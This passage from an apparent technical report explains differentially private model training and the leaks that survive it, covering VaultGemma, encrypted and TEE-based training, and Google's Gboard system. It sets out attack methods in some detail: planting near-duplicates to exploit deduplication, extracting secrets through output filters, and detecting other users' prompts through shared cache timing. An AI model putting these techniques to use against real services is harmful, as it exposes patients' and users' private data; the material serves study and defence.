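| BoolQ, yes/no questions about a text | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

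VaultGemma and GPT-2 each score higher on three of the six tests, although GPT-2 is several years older. Google's researchers likewise estimate that VaultGemma is roughly five years behind ordinary models. In return, it showed no memorisation when they gave it 50 tokens from each of about a million samples of its training text and checked whether it produced the next 50, allowing for small differences. Every ordinary Gemma model they tested had detectable memorisation.

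Private training takes more computation largely because it adds noise to every parameter's gradient. VaultGemma has a billion parameters and used σ = 0.614, so the noise in the summed gradient has a total length of about 0.614 × √10⁹, or 19,400 times the clipping limit. Averaged over a batch of 500 sequences, the noise would be 39 times the limit and far exceed the average gradient, which can be no longer than the limit. Google therefore used batches of about 518,000 sequences, which reduced the noise to 0.04 times the limit, and ran 100,000 steps on 2,048 chips.

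Private training also changes how developers should use their computing power. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models with 4.5 to 778 million parameters at 18 noise levels. They found that the best model for a given amount of computation is typically at least ten times smaller with differential privacy than without it, because large batches are a better use of the computation. Choosing the right mix of model size and batch size reduced the computation needed by a factor of 5 to 100 compared with their baselines. But more computation sometimes barely helped unless the developer also had more data or accepted a larger ε. For the hospitals, this means renting more machines may not make up for having only 30,000 records.

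Standard tests can miss some of the harm that differentially private training does to a model. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had models write encyclopedia articles, checked each factual claim, and found that VaultGemma was less accurate than the ordinary Gemma models. They also fine-tuned an older model, GPT-J, on articles about things that did not exist when it was first trained. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 32.9% to 37.7%. After differentially private fine-tuning, with ε = 8 for each 512-token sequence, accuracy was 31.6%, no better than before, even though the training loss had kept falling. The model had learned to write more like the articles without learning their facts, which is a serious problem for a hospital that wants to draft discharge summaries.

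By June 2026, Google was promoting the same software for a smaller task. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) presented it as a way for companies to fine-tune Gemma models on their own data while protecting that data from extraction.

### Is public pretraining data really public?

Fine-tuning is popular because most of the learning has already happened without noise. *Position* (Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, 2022, since updated) reports the benefit for ImageNet, a test with 1,000 types of image. The best private models trained from scratch reached about 39% accuracy at ε = 8, while a model first trained on 4 billion web images without privacy protection reached 86.8% at ε = 1.

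Their main objection is that this ε does not cover the people in the web data. They describe a real man, Peter W., whose phone number GPT-2 can complete because he once included it in a report to the government. Suppose a company fine-tunes GPT-2 on its customers' messages at ε = 0.1 and advertises the result as private. If Peter W. types his name, the model supplies his number. The company can truthfully say that its guarantee covered only the messages, but that probably won't satisfy him. GPT-2's training data also included a long chat about politics whose participants probably did not know that anyone had posted it.

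Tramèr and colleagues argue that a model can cause harm beyond that of publishing the data, even if anyone could already have found it, because the model spreads the information to people who were not looking for it. They compare this to the harm someone causes by collecting and reposting a stranger's scattered details. They also doubt that explaining the guarantee better would be enough, because people already struggle to understand differential privacy when it covers all the data. Their argument is strongest against the label "private model", which is misleading when a hospital could accurately say "our patients' records have ε = 1, and the web data have no protection".

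VaultGemma protects training data more directly, because its guarantee includes the pretraining data. Google's model card, *vaultgemma-1b*, recommends the model as a base for fine-tuning in fields such as healthcare. But the unit of privacy matters here too, since a phone number that appears on many web pages is much less protected than one that appears once.

Tramèr and colleagues also questioned whether public pretraining helps with sensitive tasks. Researchers often tested pretraining on ImageNet and fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes all appear in ImageNet. Medical images may have no such counterpart on the web. Later evidence is more favourable. In *Position*, Tramèr and colleagues cite work that came close to the accuracy of ordinary training on chest X-rays, but did not compare this with private training from scratch. *On the Benefits of Public Representations for Private Transfer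 Learning* (2023) made that comparison on three datasets very different from the public data and found improvements of up to 67%. However, *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) proves, for a simple network, that the error after private fine-tuning grows as the public and private data diverge. For images that differ greatly from the public data, *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) considers the benefit unclear, while the evidence for language is better.

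Another objection is that the models that gain most from public pretraining are often too large for a clinic to run on its own computers. The hospitals' patients then get a better privacy guarantee, but the clinics have to send their own patients' data to a provider.

### Query limits and restricted access

The hospitals could restrict access instead of adding noise. They could keep the model on a server, limit the number of queries or return only a label. These measures stop some attacks. The attacks that Banaei and colleagues tested, for example, need the probability of each token, which many commercial services don't reveal. A clinic that sees only "high-risk" or "low-risk" also learns less about the loss on Anna's record than one that sees an exact score.

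But a query limit has to be very low to protect the training data. With exact scores, an attacker can learn the sign of the mutation's weight from two queries and the whole linear model from 11. A limit of 100 queries per clinic becomes 10,000 if a hundred clinics share their answers, or if one attacker opens a hundred accounts. Ahmed and colleagues extracted books using only the text that the services returned, so hiding the probabilities didn't prevent the extraction. Refusals and filters are similarly unreliable because they have to recognise each attack, while a bound on ε holds however the attacker queries the model.

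Query limits are more useful when every answer contains noise. If each answer satisfies ε = 0.01 and the server stops after 100 answers, basic composition limits the total to ε = 1, even if all the clinics collude. The limit must apply to all the clinics combined, and once they reach it, the service must stop answering or accept a larger ε. A model trained with DP-SGD needs no such limit, because all the privacy loss occurs when the hospitals train it, before any clinic sends a query.

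## Combining protections to cover every stage

To protect their records from both the provider and the clinics, the hospitals can run differentially private training inside an encrypted computation that outputs only the noisy model. They then have to show that the provider learns no more from its ciphertexts and messages than it would from the noisy model alone.

### From a private output to a private view

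A party's view consists of its inputs, its random numbers and every message it receives during a protocol. To prove a protocol secure, cryptographers describe a simulator, a program that gets only what the party is meant to learn and produces a fake view that nobody can distinguish from the real one. If such a simulator exists, the party learns nothing from the messages that it could not have produced itself.

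In the secure aggregation example, the hospitals sent the masked numbers 97, 58 and 66, and the server learned that the total was 21 modulo 100. A simulator that knows only this total can pick two random numbers, say 12 and 80, and then choose 29 as the third so that the sum is 121, which is 21 modulo 100. The simulator produces every possible set of three messages with the same probability as the real protocol.

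Suppose the hospitals add enough noise to make the total (ε, δ)-differentially private. The simulator builds the fake view from that total without using the records again, so the fake view has the same guarantee by immunity to post-processing. If the masks are perfectly random, the real view has this guarantee too.

Real protocols use pseudorandom masks or ciphertexts, which an observer with unlimited computing power could tell from random numbers. Let γ be the largest difference in probability that any feasible test can find between the real and fake views. For every such test A,

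Pr[A(view(D)) = 1] ≤ Pr[A(fake(D)) = 1] + γ

≤ e^ε · Pr[A(fake(D′)) = 1] + δ + γ

≤ e^ε · Pr[A(view(D′)) = 1] + δ + (1 + e^ε)γ.

The cryptography therefore leaves ε unchanged and adds (1 + e^ε)γ to δ. With γ = 2⁻¹²⁸ and ε = 1, the increase in δ is about 10⁻³⁸. Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann (2026), who reviewed 22 systems in *SoK: Enhancing Cryptographic Collaborative Learning with Differential Privacy*, also consider the effect of typical security parameters negligible.

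Computational differential privacy is a guarantee that holds only against feasible amounts of computing power. *Computational Differential Privacy* (Mironov, Pandey and colleagues, 2009) proposed several definitions of it. The simplest replaces "every set of outputs" in the ordinary definition with "every feasible test". A stronger one requires that the view look like the output of some mechanism that is private against any amount of computing power. The strictest, SIM⁺-CDP, requires a simulator that can rebuild the view from the differentially private output alone, as in the argument above.

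Accepting this limit on the adversary's computing power can make results much more accurate. Suppose two hospitals have each tested the same n patients and want to know how many results differ. Mironov and colleagues give a protocol with computational privacy whose error does not grow with n. Randomised response protects against an adversary with unlimited computing power, but its error is of order √n, or about 100 for 10,000 patients. They report a later proof that a gap of this kind is unavoidable.

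The disadvantage is that one guarantee may outlast the other. The clinics' guarantee comes from the noise in the model, so it holds however powerful computers become, whereas the guarantee against the provider holds only while the cryptography remains secure.

### Every party and every coalition

Proving privacy against each party separately does not prove it against parties that pool their views. Suppose hospitals A, B and C share one secret key for homomorphic encryption, and the provider trains on their ciphertexts and adds noise. On its own, the provider sees only ciphertexts, which a simulator can replace with encryptions of zero, and hospital B sees only the noisy model. But if hospital B gives the provider the key, the provider can decrypt every record from hospitals A and C. Threshold encryption prevents this by splitting the key among the hospitals, so that decryption requires two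 or all three of them.

The provider may also query the finished model on its own. If training reveals only the noisy model, these queries don't weaken privacy further, because a simulator that has the model can answer them too. But the provider often sees more during training, such as which encrypted records go into each batch.

This matters because DP-SGD's guarantee usually depends on keeping the batches secret. In the earlier example of a thousand training steps, each with ε₀ = 1 for the records in its batch, random sampling reduced the total ε to about 3.1. A provider that can follow Anna's ciphertext knows which batches contain it. If ten do, basic composition only limits her privacy loss against the provider to 10. The guarantee against a clinic alone is 3.1, but a clinic that colludes with the provider also sees what the provider sees, so the guarantee against both is 10.

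Secure computation also doesn't limit what a party can learn by choosing its inputs cleverly. Using an attack that Mironov and colleagues describe, hospital B could repeat the comparison of test results, changing one of its own entries each time, to work out hospital A's results one by one.

### Where to add the noise

The hospitals can add noise at several points. The table compares the options for a count of HIV-positive patients at ε = 1, with 30,000 patients in total.

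| Where the noise enters | Standard deviation | Whom a patient has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| On each patient's device | 166 | The device |
| At each hospital, in full | 2.4 | Her own hospital |
| Split among the hospitals | 1.4 | Her own hospital, and the others to add their shares and not reveal them |
| Inside MPC | 1.4 | Enough of the servers not to collude |
| Inside a TEE | 1.4 | The chip maker, the program and whoever can reach the machine |
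| At a trusted trainer | 1.4 | The trainer, which sees every record |

The last four options are equally accurate, but they differ in who knows the noise. A hospital that added a share of the noise can subtract that share from the result. If the servers draw the noise jointly inside MPC, nobody knows any of it. Capano and colleagues also describe an arrangement that takes less computation, in which a separate server draws the noise in plaintext but does not receive the result. This does not protect a published statistic, because that server could subtract the noise from it.

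Drawing noise inside MPC is difficult. The servers can easily produce random bits that none of them knows by combining bits that each of them picks. But turning these bits into Laplace or Gaussian noise may require functions such as logarithms, which the servers have to approximate with additions and multiplications. *Revisiting Continuous Noise Sampling for Multi-Party Differential Privacy* (2026) warns that protocols using floating-point numbers have the same rounding flaws as ordinary noise generators, and that these flaws can be even more dangerous in MPC.

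A rounding flaw can break the guarantee completely. Suppose the noise generator can produce 1.30 but, because of rounding, never 0.30. If the hospitals publish a count of 141.30, the true count could be 140 but not 141. Someone who knows every result except Anna's, and has counted 140 positives among them, now knows that she is negative.

### Adding up releases

Suppose the hospitals publish a statistic at ε = 0.5 and then two versions of a model, at ε = 1 and ε = 2, all from the same patients' records. By basic composition, the total ε is 3.5. Someone who sees all three releases can multiply the odds of a suspicion by up to 33, so a suspicion of 10% could rise to 79%. Computing the releases under encryption would not lower this total, because the privacy loss comes from what the hospitals published. A patient whose record went only into the second version of the model has a total of 2.

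Since such totals usually overstate the loss, developers who train with Gaussian noise often use zero-concentrated differential privacy, or zCDP, which Mark Bun and Thomas Steinke introduced in 2016. A mechanism M satisfies ρ-zCDP if, for all adjacent datasets D and D′ and every α > 1,

D_α(M(D)‖M(D′)) ≤ ρα.

Here D_α is the Rényi divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions P and Q are:

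D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1)) · ln Σₓ P(x)^α · Q(x)^(1 − α).

A larger α gives more weight to outputs that are much more likely under P than under Q. The definition therefore limits both the typical privacy loss and how often much larger losses can occur.

If one person can change a result by at most Δ, Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ gives ρ = Δ²/(2σ²). Seeing the output multiplies an observer's odds by a factor whose logarithm follows a normal distribution with mean ρ and variance 2ρ. At ρ = 0.215, this factor lies between about 0.64 and 2.4 two-thirds of the time.

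Values of ρ add up across releases, and developers can convert the total into an ordinary guarantee with

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ)).

With δ = 10⁻⁶, a single release at ρ = 0.01 has ε ≈ 0.75. Adding up ε for a hundred such releases gives about 75, but their total ρ is 1, which converts to ε ≈ 8.4.

### HybridAlpha

*HybridAlpha* (Xu, Baracaldo and colleagues, 2019) combines federated learning with functional encryption and differential privacy, and is designed to provide both local and global privacy. Two of its authors later helped write the taxonomy of local, global and full privacy.

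In each training round, every hospital trains the model on its own records, adds its share of the noise, encrypts the result with its own public key and sends it to the provider. The provider asks a trusted authority for a function key with the weights (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). With this key, the provider can decrypt the average of the three updates but none of them separately. Each hospital sends only one message per training round, while comparable systems need two or three rounds of communication.

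A curious provider could instead ask for a key with the weights (1, 0, 0), which would reveal hospital A's update with only a third of the intended noise variance. The authority therefore runs a filter that rejects a request unless at least t participants have a weight above zero and all those weights are equal. The threshold t must be at least n/2 + 1 for n participants. With three hospitals, t is three, so no hospital can drop out.

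This filter has a gap because it checks each request separately. Suppose there are ten participants and t is six. The provider can request one key for the average of all ten and another for the average of nine, and both requests pass. If the provider applies both keys to the same ciphertexts, it can subtract nine times the second average from ten times the first and obtain the omitted participant's update, protected only by that participant's small share of the noise. To prevent this, each key would have to work for only one round, and the authority would have to issue only one key per round.

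In a test with ten participants, the system trained a network of 118,110 parameters to recognise handwritten digits at ε = 0.5. Encrypting an update took about 4 seconds, compared with about 35 for two systems based on homomorphic encryption. On average, *HybridAlpha* reports 68% less training time and 92% less data transfer than existing cryptographic systems, with the same accuracy. The model was more accurate than one trained with local noise but less accurate than one trained without noise. The researchers simulated all the participants on one machine, without network delays, and set t to five, below their own minimum of six.

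The main weakness is that everyone has to trust the authority. *HybridAlpha* suggests that a central bank could play this role for other banks. A later system, EncCluster, uses a decentralised form of functional encryption that needs no authority. But *Balancing Privacy-Quality-Efficiency in Federated Learning through Round-Based Interleaving of Protection Techniques* (2026) found that this kind of encryption took over 3,000 times as long per client as homomorphic encryption.

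### Training on secret shares

The hospitals can avoid relying on a single authority by running DP-SGD inside MPC. Jin, Rachuri and colleagues (2026) do this in *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Vertical Federated Learning* for organisations that hold different facts about the same people. For example, if a laboratory has patients' blood values, a hospital has their symptoms and a testing centre has their HIV results, none of them can compute a gradient alone.

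Each organisation first runs its own columns through a model that stays fixed during training. It splits the resulting numbers into secret shares for three servers, and the testing centre does the same with the HIV results. The servers then train a shared model by running each step of DP-SGD on the shares, without seeing any of the underlying values. They add Gaussian noise that they generated jointly before training. The method assumes that all the servers follow the protocol and that at most one tries to infer private data from what it receives.

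The organisations know the order of the patients, because they had to line up their records. If the servers took batches in that order, everyone would know which steps used Anna's record. The servers can therefore shuffle the shares before each pass through the data, using a protocol that hides the new order even from themselves.

Shuffling a large dataset this way is slow, so Jin and colleagues also offer a version that uses correlated noise and lets the batches follow a known order. Suppose training has two steps, and each patient takes part in only one. With independent noise of variance 1 in each step, the total noise has variance 2. The servers could instead add z₁ in the first step and z₂ − ½z₁ in the second, so that part of the noise cancels. To give the same privacy guarantee, they need to raise the variance of z₁ and z₂ to 1.25 each, but the total variance still falls to 1.25 × (1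 + ¼) ≈ 1.56.

Training only the shared part of the model inside MPC saves a lot of computation. Jin and colleagues report competitive accuracy on two image datasets over a wide range of ε. They can also use networks as complex as ResNet-18, which they say was infeasible when all training took place inside MPC.

Capano and colleagues found that full training on encrypted data was up to 1,000 times slower than ordinary training. Clipping alone took up to half of the running time because it requires comparisons and an inverse square root. They also describe PEA, a system in which the data owners extract features from their images and encrypt those features. The servers then train a simple logistic regression with differential privacy. On the CIFAR-10 images, this matched the accuracy of a neural network and was 100 times faster. The same approach would suit hospitals that want to use scans,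 since they could run a public image model on their own computers and encrypt only its output.

### Google's confidential federated computations

Google's newest system for its Android keyboard, Gboard, uses TEEs instead of MPC. Eichner and colleagues published the design in 2024, and Daly and colleagues reported in 2026 that Google had put it into production to train language models. Phones used to compute model updates themselves, but now they encrypt their training examples and upload them to Google's servers, which do the training.

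A key service running in a group of TEEs holds the decryption keys. Before uploading anything, a phone receives the service's public key and an access policy. The policy contains the full Python training program and the hashes of the software that will run it. It can also cap privacy loss, and an example policy from Daly and colleagues stops the program if ρ would exceed 0.58.

The phone checks that both the policy and the key service's software are in a public transparency log. It then encrypts its data and binds the data to the policy, so nobody can change the rules later. The phone has nothing more to do after the upload.

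When training starts, the main TEE requests the decryption keys from the key service. The service supplies them only if attestation shows that the TEE is running the software and program named in the policy. The main TEE can pass work to other TEEs after checking them in the same way. The program adds correlated noise during training and releases only noisy versions of the model.

The key service also tracks how often programs have used the data, to prevent repeated runs with fresh noise. This limits where a program can restart after a crash. Suppose a program releases a model every ten rounds, saves its progress after every round and crashes in round 206. It may restart from the progress saved after any of rounds 200 to 205, but not from an earlier point, because it would then release the model from round 200 again with different noise.

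The program inside the TEE adds all the noise, whereas in distributed differential privacy each phone adds a share. The guarantee for Anna's phone, or any other, therefore holds even if every other upload is fake.

Google can also keep part of its code secret. Differential privacy holds no matter what each person's data contain, so a secret function can transform one person's data before the public program clips them and adds noise. The secret function must process each person's data separately and keep no information from one person to the next. Otherwise it could replace everyone else's data with copies of Anna's, and the noise would be far too small to hide her.

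### What Google gained

For a Japanese model, the new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all. The old system trained for 38 days and used data from only 8.5 million of the 35.5 million available phones. Of the rest, 20.5 million never received a training task, and 6.5 million received one but never finished it. The six days and the 38 days are not directly comparable, because the six days cover only the uploads and training came afterwards.

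Having all the data in advance also reduces the noise needed, because the program can limit and space out the use of each phone's data. Training for one English model used 11.8 million uploads, with 6,500 in each of 5,000 rounds. That is 32.5 million uses in total, so no phone's data had to appear more than three times, and the program could space those appearances about 1,800 rounds apart. In the old system, one phone could take part up to eight times, with as few as 561 rounds in between. The old system would have needed 1.8 times as much noise to reach ρ = 0.232.

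Daly and colleagues then compared English models on live keyboards, with 3.5 million devices in each group. The best new model had ρ = 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the existing one, and training took three weeks instead of two months. Users' typing speed and the share of words they corrected did not change significantly.

Google calls this a privacy budget three times smaller, but the improvement looks more modest in terms of ε, because ε grows roughly with the square root of ρ. At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the two ρ values convert to ε ≈ 4.7 and ε ≈ 8.3. Each covers only one training run. If the same phone contributed to ten such models, its total ρ could reach 2.15, or ε ≈ 16.

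The system has so far trained models with at most 10 million parameters, a hundredth of VaultGemma's size. Larger models may need GPUs inside the TEEs and faster communication between machines. Google can also see which encrypted uploads the program uses in each round, so the privacy guarantee cannot include the extra protection that secret sampling would provide. Daly and colleagues suggest shuffling the uploads or having the program request more uploads than it needs.

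Eichner and colleagues acknowledge that an operator could also delay the deletion of keys past the deadline. TEEs have no trusted clock, so the operator could give the key service an outdated time and keep the data readable for longer than promised.

### Stronger guarantees for data that leave the phone

Google's original version of federated learning kept raw data on the phone, but the privacy guarantee for its keyboard models relied on Google's servers to add the noise, and users could not check that they did. In the new system, what people type leaves the phone only in encrypted form, and outsiders can read the program that will process it. Daly and colleagues describe the result as the first externally verifiable guarantee of central differential privacy in federated learning.

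The location of the data is therefore a poor guide to who can read them. Under Xu and colleagues' taxonomy, the new system comes close to full privacy, with the noise providing global privacy and the TEEs providing primary local privacy. But an attacker who breaks the new TEEs could read the training examples themselves, whereas one who broke into the old servers could find model updates. The verifiable guarantee is stronger only as long as the TEEs work, and Eichner and colleagues see adding MPC as a way to protect the data if the TEEs fail.

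### Protecting queries to the finished model

None of this protects the patients whose data the clinics later submit as queries, so the clinics still need a separate guarantee.

The simplest solution is to give each clinic a copy of the model to run on its own computer. The provider then sees neither the query nor the answer. If the model is differentially private, handing out copies does not weaken the guarantee for the training records. Gboard's language models can likewise run on the phone and make predictions without sending what the user types to a server.

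If the model is too large for a clinic's computers, or its owner wants to keep it secret, the provider has to run it. Xu and colleagues suggest combining private training with a separate method for private predictions, such as converting the finished model into a form that can process encrypted queries. For a small model, homomorphic encryption or MPC may be fast enough. For a large language model, a TEE is currently the only one of the three that can answer at close to normal speed. The clinic then has to trust the hardware and the people with access to it, even if the hospitals trained the model without trusting either.

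## Leaks between separately protected stages

Suppose the hospitals train their model with differential privacy inside an encrypted computation, and the provider answers the clinics' queries inside a TEE. Patients' data can still leak through the ordinary steps around these protections, such as deleting duplicate records or blocking certain answers. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) call such leaks privacy side channels in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*. Unlike the hardware side channels that threaten TEEs, they come from the software's intended behaviour.

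These leaks usually come from a step in which one person's data affect how the system treats someone else's. DP-SGD's guarantee is defined for two training sets that differ by one record. If an earlier step reads the whole collection, removing Anna's record can change many of the records that reach DP-SGD, and a guarantee for one record no longer covers her.

### Removing duplicates before private training

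Developers remove duplicates because models memorise repeated data more easily. Some programs delete every copy of a repeated record, while others keep one. Many also treat similar records as duplicates.

Suppose hospital B knows Anna's laboratory values and wants to find out whether she is in hospital A's data. It invents patients whose values are close enough to Anna's to count as duplicates of her record, but not close enough to count as duplicates of each other. If Anna is in the data, the deduplication program deletes the invented patients or keeps only one record of the group, and if she isn't, they all stay. Hospital B then tests whether the finished model has learned the invented patients, which is easier than testing for Anna because B can design them to be easy for the model to memorize.

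Several records can each count as duplicates of a target without counting as duplicates of each other. For images, Debenedetti and colleagues used a similarity score that is 1 for a perfect match, and the program treated two images as duplicates if they scored at least 0.9. They aimed for a score of 0.9 between each invented image and the target, so two invented images can score as low as 0.9² = 0.81 with each other, which is below the threshold.

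Even without this construction, deduplication made membership inference far easier. When the program deleted all exact copies, an attack using one mislabelled copy of the target identified 98% of members while wrongly flagging 0.01% of non-members. Without deduplication, the best attack tested identified 6.3% of members.

They then tested differential privacy by placing 256 near-duplicates of a target image in the CIFAR-10 dataset, removing duplicates, and training 128 models with DP-SGD. The original collection either included or omitted the target image. From the success of membership inference, they estimated that the true privacy loss was at least 7.5, 17 and 22 for stated ε values of 1, 1.5 and 3. An ε of 7.5 lets an observer's odds change by a factor of about 1,800, compared with 2.7 for an ε of 1.

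DP-SGD worked correctly in this experiment. Its guarantee applied to the data left after deduplication, where the two versions of the dataset differed by 256 images instead of one. At ε = 1, the general rule allows a total privacy loss of up to 256 when 256 records change, so a loss of 7.5 is consistent with the theory.

Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend removing duplicates. The attack requires someone to plant data, whereas ordinary repetition weakens a patient's guarantee even without an attacker. The hospitals can partly avoid the conflict by merging repeated records of the same patient, which creates no dependence between people if the unit of privacy is the patient.

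Defences against malicious participants in federated learning can cause a similar leak. FoolsGold, for example, reduces the influence of clients whose updates look alike, because colluding attackers tend to send similar updates. An attacker can therefore imitate a target client's data and check whether the model learns from the attacker's updates. If it doesn't, the target is probably taking part. In a small test with five ordinary clients, this method was right 85% of the time, compared with 67.5% for an attack that did not exploit the defence.

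### Filters on the model's output

Some services block any output that matches their training data, to stop the model from reproducing it. But the blocking can itself reveal what the data contains. If a clinic gets the model to generate a sentence from Anna's referral letter and the filter blocks it, the clinic learns that the letter was in the training data.

Differentially private training doesn't help, because the filter uses the original text. Adding one letter can change a sentence's probability of being blocked from 0 to 1, which violates differential privacy for any finite ε and small δ.

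Debenedetti and colleagues tested how much such a filter can leak by adding 1,000 secret cryptographic keys to the filter of a language model that had never seen the keys. They recovered about 90% of them, using an average of around 340,000 queries. A strict query limit would make this much harder, although checking a single sentence takes far fewer queries. They also used the filter in GitHub Copilot, a commercial programming assistant, to infer that Copilot's training data ended in October 2021.

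A language model's vocabulary can leak private information too. Developers usually build this list of tokens from frequent strings in their text, and GPT-2's list includes the usernames of individual Reddit members. If the hospitals built a vocabulary from patients' letters, an unusual name could become a token. DP-SGD would not cover the choice of tokens, and every clinic with a copy of the model would also have the list. The hospitals can avoid this by using an existing vocabulary built from public text.

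### Filters and caches that users share

The clinics' queries can leak in the same way. An attacker may submit many slightly altered versions of one input to trick a model into a wrong answer, so some defences store a fingerprint of every recent query and reject new queries that are too similar to a stored one. The defence works best if it compares queries from all users, because attackers can open several accounts. But if a clinic submits Anna's values and the service rejects them, the clinic learns that somebody else has probably asked about her.

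Debenedetti and colleagues tested this attack on 1,000 images that users had submitted and 1,000 that they had not, and it identified every image correctly. Patients' laboratory values may resemble each other more often than those photographs did, so a rejection could be weaker evidence in the hospital example. Keeping a separate history for each user would stop the leak but weaken the defence.

Prompt caching creates a similar problem in language model services. In most current models, the intermediate values for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so a provider can store these values and reuse them when another prompt begins with the same text. This saves computation and makes the reply start sooner. An attacker who shares the cache can therefore send a prompt and tell from a faster reply that someone recently sent one with the same beginning.

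Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, looked for this time difference at 17 providers in September and October 2024. They compared response times for new random prompts with those for prompts whose first 95% another user had already sent. They found caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache among all their customers for at least one model. OpenAI, for instance, shared an embedding model's cache among all customers, but shared GPT-4o mini's only within an organisation. At least five providers made changes after Gu and colleagues reported the results.

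Giving each customer a separate cache doesn't help if another company sends their requests through a shared account. OpenRouter, a gateway to models from many providers, does this by default, using its own account with each provider. Fahey (2026), in *CacheProbe*, tested the effect in November and December 2025 with pairs of users who had separate accounts.

| Provider | Direct access | Through OpenRouter's account | Through OpenRouter with each user's own provider account |
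|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | No sharing found | Cache hits in 100% of tests | No sharing found |
| OpenAI | No sharing found | Cache hits in 4.8% of tests | No sharing found |
| Fireworks | No sharing found | Replies began after 0.386 s on average, instead of 0.428 s | No sharing found |

The Groq and OpenAI figures come from the providers' responses, which report how many tokens were read from the cache, so an attacker would not need to measure response times. The providers had separated their customers correctly, but they treated each account as one trust domain, and OpenRouter's account contained many trust domains.

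Fahey used random prompts and one model per provider, and did not reconstruct any real user's prompt. A long medical history would be hard to guess from nothing, but a clinic that uses a standard form may send prompts that differ only in a name and a diagnosis, and an attacker who knows the form could test likely combinations. Running the model in a TEE would not remove this risk if users still shared a cache, because the attacker needs only the response time.

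### Choosing hyperparameters

Before the final training run, developers choose hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate or the clipping limit), usually by training many models and keeping the settings that work best. As a shortcut, they often do this without privacy protection and use DP-SGD only for the final run. The stated ε then does not cover anything the chosen settings reveal about the records.

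*Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy* (Papernot and Steinke, 2021) gives an example with 40 records in two classes and a setting α that controls how heavily training penalises errors. With eight outliers added, the best value of α was about 8, but without them, increasing α made the model worse. Someone who sees that the developers chose 8 can therefore infer that the outliers were in the data. A single patient among 30,000 would rarely have such an effect, but the ε of the final training run does not rule it out.

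Even if every trial run is private, selecting the best of a fixed number of runs can leak more than a single run does. Suppose each run satisfies ε = 1 and gets a poor score with probability 73% if Anna's record is in the data and 27% if it isn't. The best of ten runs scores poorly only if all ten do. The probability of this is about 4.4% with her record and 0.0002% without it, a ratio of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. For m runs, the total privacy loss can be as high as mε, so basic composition gives the exact worst case here.

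Papernot and Steinke solve this by making the number of runs, K, random. In one version,

Pr[K = k] = (1 − γ)^k / (k · ln(1/γ)),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that the developers choose. They pick the settings for each run at random and publish only the best result. If each run, including its score, satisfies ε with δ = 0, the whole search satisfies 2ε however large the average number of runs is. An earlier method by Jingcheng Liu and Kunal Talwar gave 3ε.

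Randomizing the number of runs helps because a poor best score may then just reflect a small number of runs. With γ = 0.01, the average is about 21 runs, but there is a 21% chance of only one. In Anna's example, the probability of a poor best score becomes 28% with her record and 6.7% without it. The ratio is about 4.2, well below the limit of e², or about 7.4.

This protection requires the number of runs to stay secret. For an observer who knows there were ten runs, the ratio could again be as high as 22,000. The provider could probably estimate the number from how long the job took, even if it could not read the data or the discarded models. If the provider also sees the finished model, the 2ε guarantee holds against the clinics but not against the provider.

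The high chance of a single run is also inconvenient. In a test on handwritten digits, Papernot and Steinke got the best balance of privacy and accuracy by drawing the number of runs, K, from a Poisson distribution. For training with Gaussian noise, the privacy loss then grows only logarithmically with the average number of runs. But their results do not apply to searches that use earlier scores to choose the next settings, as many popular tuning programs do. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide, describes private hyperparameter tuning as "in its infancy".

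Even a doubled ε may be more than a developer can accept. In that case, Papernot and Steinke suggest stating two figures, one for the final run alone and a larger one that includes the search. Only the larger figure covers all the training runs on the hospitals' patient records.

### Correcting for data preparation

Filling in missing values also makes people's records depend on each other. Suppose 300 of the hospitals' 30,000 patients have no CD4 count, and the hospitals fill in the average of the other patients' counts. Changing Anna's record changes that average and therefore the 300 filled-in records. Under the rule for groups, the guarantee would weaken from ε to 301ε.

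*Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing* (Hu, Sanyal and Schölkopf, 2024) obtains a much smaller figure by also considering how far each record moves. If the hospitals treat each record as a list of numbers and scale it to a length of at most 1, changing Anna's record moves the average by at most 2/29,700. The 300 filled-in records then move by a total of at most 600/29,700, or about 0.02. Suppose changing Anna's own record changes a statistic by at most 1, and moving the other records changes it by no more than the total distance they move. The overall change is then at most about 1.02, so Laplace noise meant to give ε gives about 1.02ε.

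The table applies their formulas for Laplace noise to several common steps, under the same assumptions. Here n is the number of records. For the two steps involving near-duplicates, p is the number of records that one person's record can affect, which may be up to twice the size of the largest group of near-duplicates.

| Step | Corrected guarantee | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in m missing values with the average | ε(1 + 2m/(n − m)) | 1.02ε for m = 300, n = 30,000 |
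| Replacing near-duplicates within distance η by their average | ε(1 + ηp) | 1.1ε for η = 0.01, p = 10 |
| Deleting near-duplicates | ε(1 + p) | 11ε for p = 10 |
| Compressing records to the k directions in which they vary most | ε(1 + 12.2/g), where g is the gap between the k-th and next eigenvalue of the covariance matrix | 123ε for g = 0.1 |
| Rescaling each feature to a standard deviation of 1 | ε(1 + 4/s³), where s is the smallest original standard deviation | 149ε for s = 0.3 |

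Hu and colleagues describe the typical increase as minimal and of constant order, meaning that it does not grow with the number of records. It can still be large. With ten features and records of length at most 1, the smallest standard deviation cannot exceed about 0.32, so the formula for rescaling gives an upper limit of at least 127ε, though the true loss may be much lower. The hospitals could avoid this increase entirely by dividing each laboratory value by a fixed number from a medical textbook instead of one computed from their patients.

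The corrections also assume that the data are reasonably well behaved. If hospital B plants hundreds of near-duplicates of Anna's record, p is in the hundreds and the corrected guarantee for deleting duplicates becomes useless. Hu and colleagues handle such cases with propose-test-release, a method that calculates how many records would have to change before the data violated the assumption, adds noise to that number, and stops if the result is too low. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶ for the test, it stops at about 14.5 or below. The test adds its own ε to the total.

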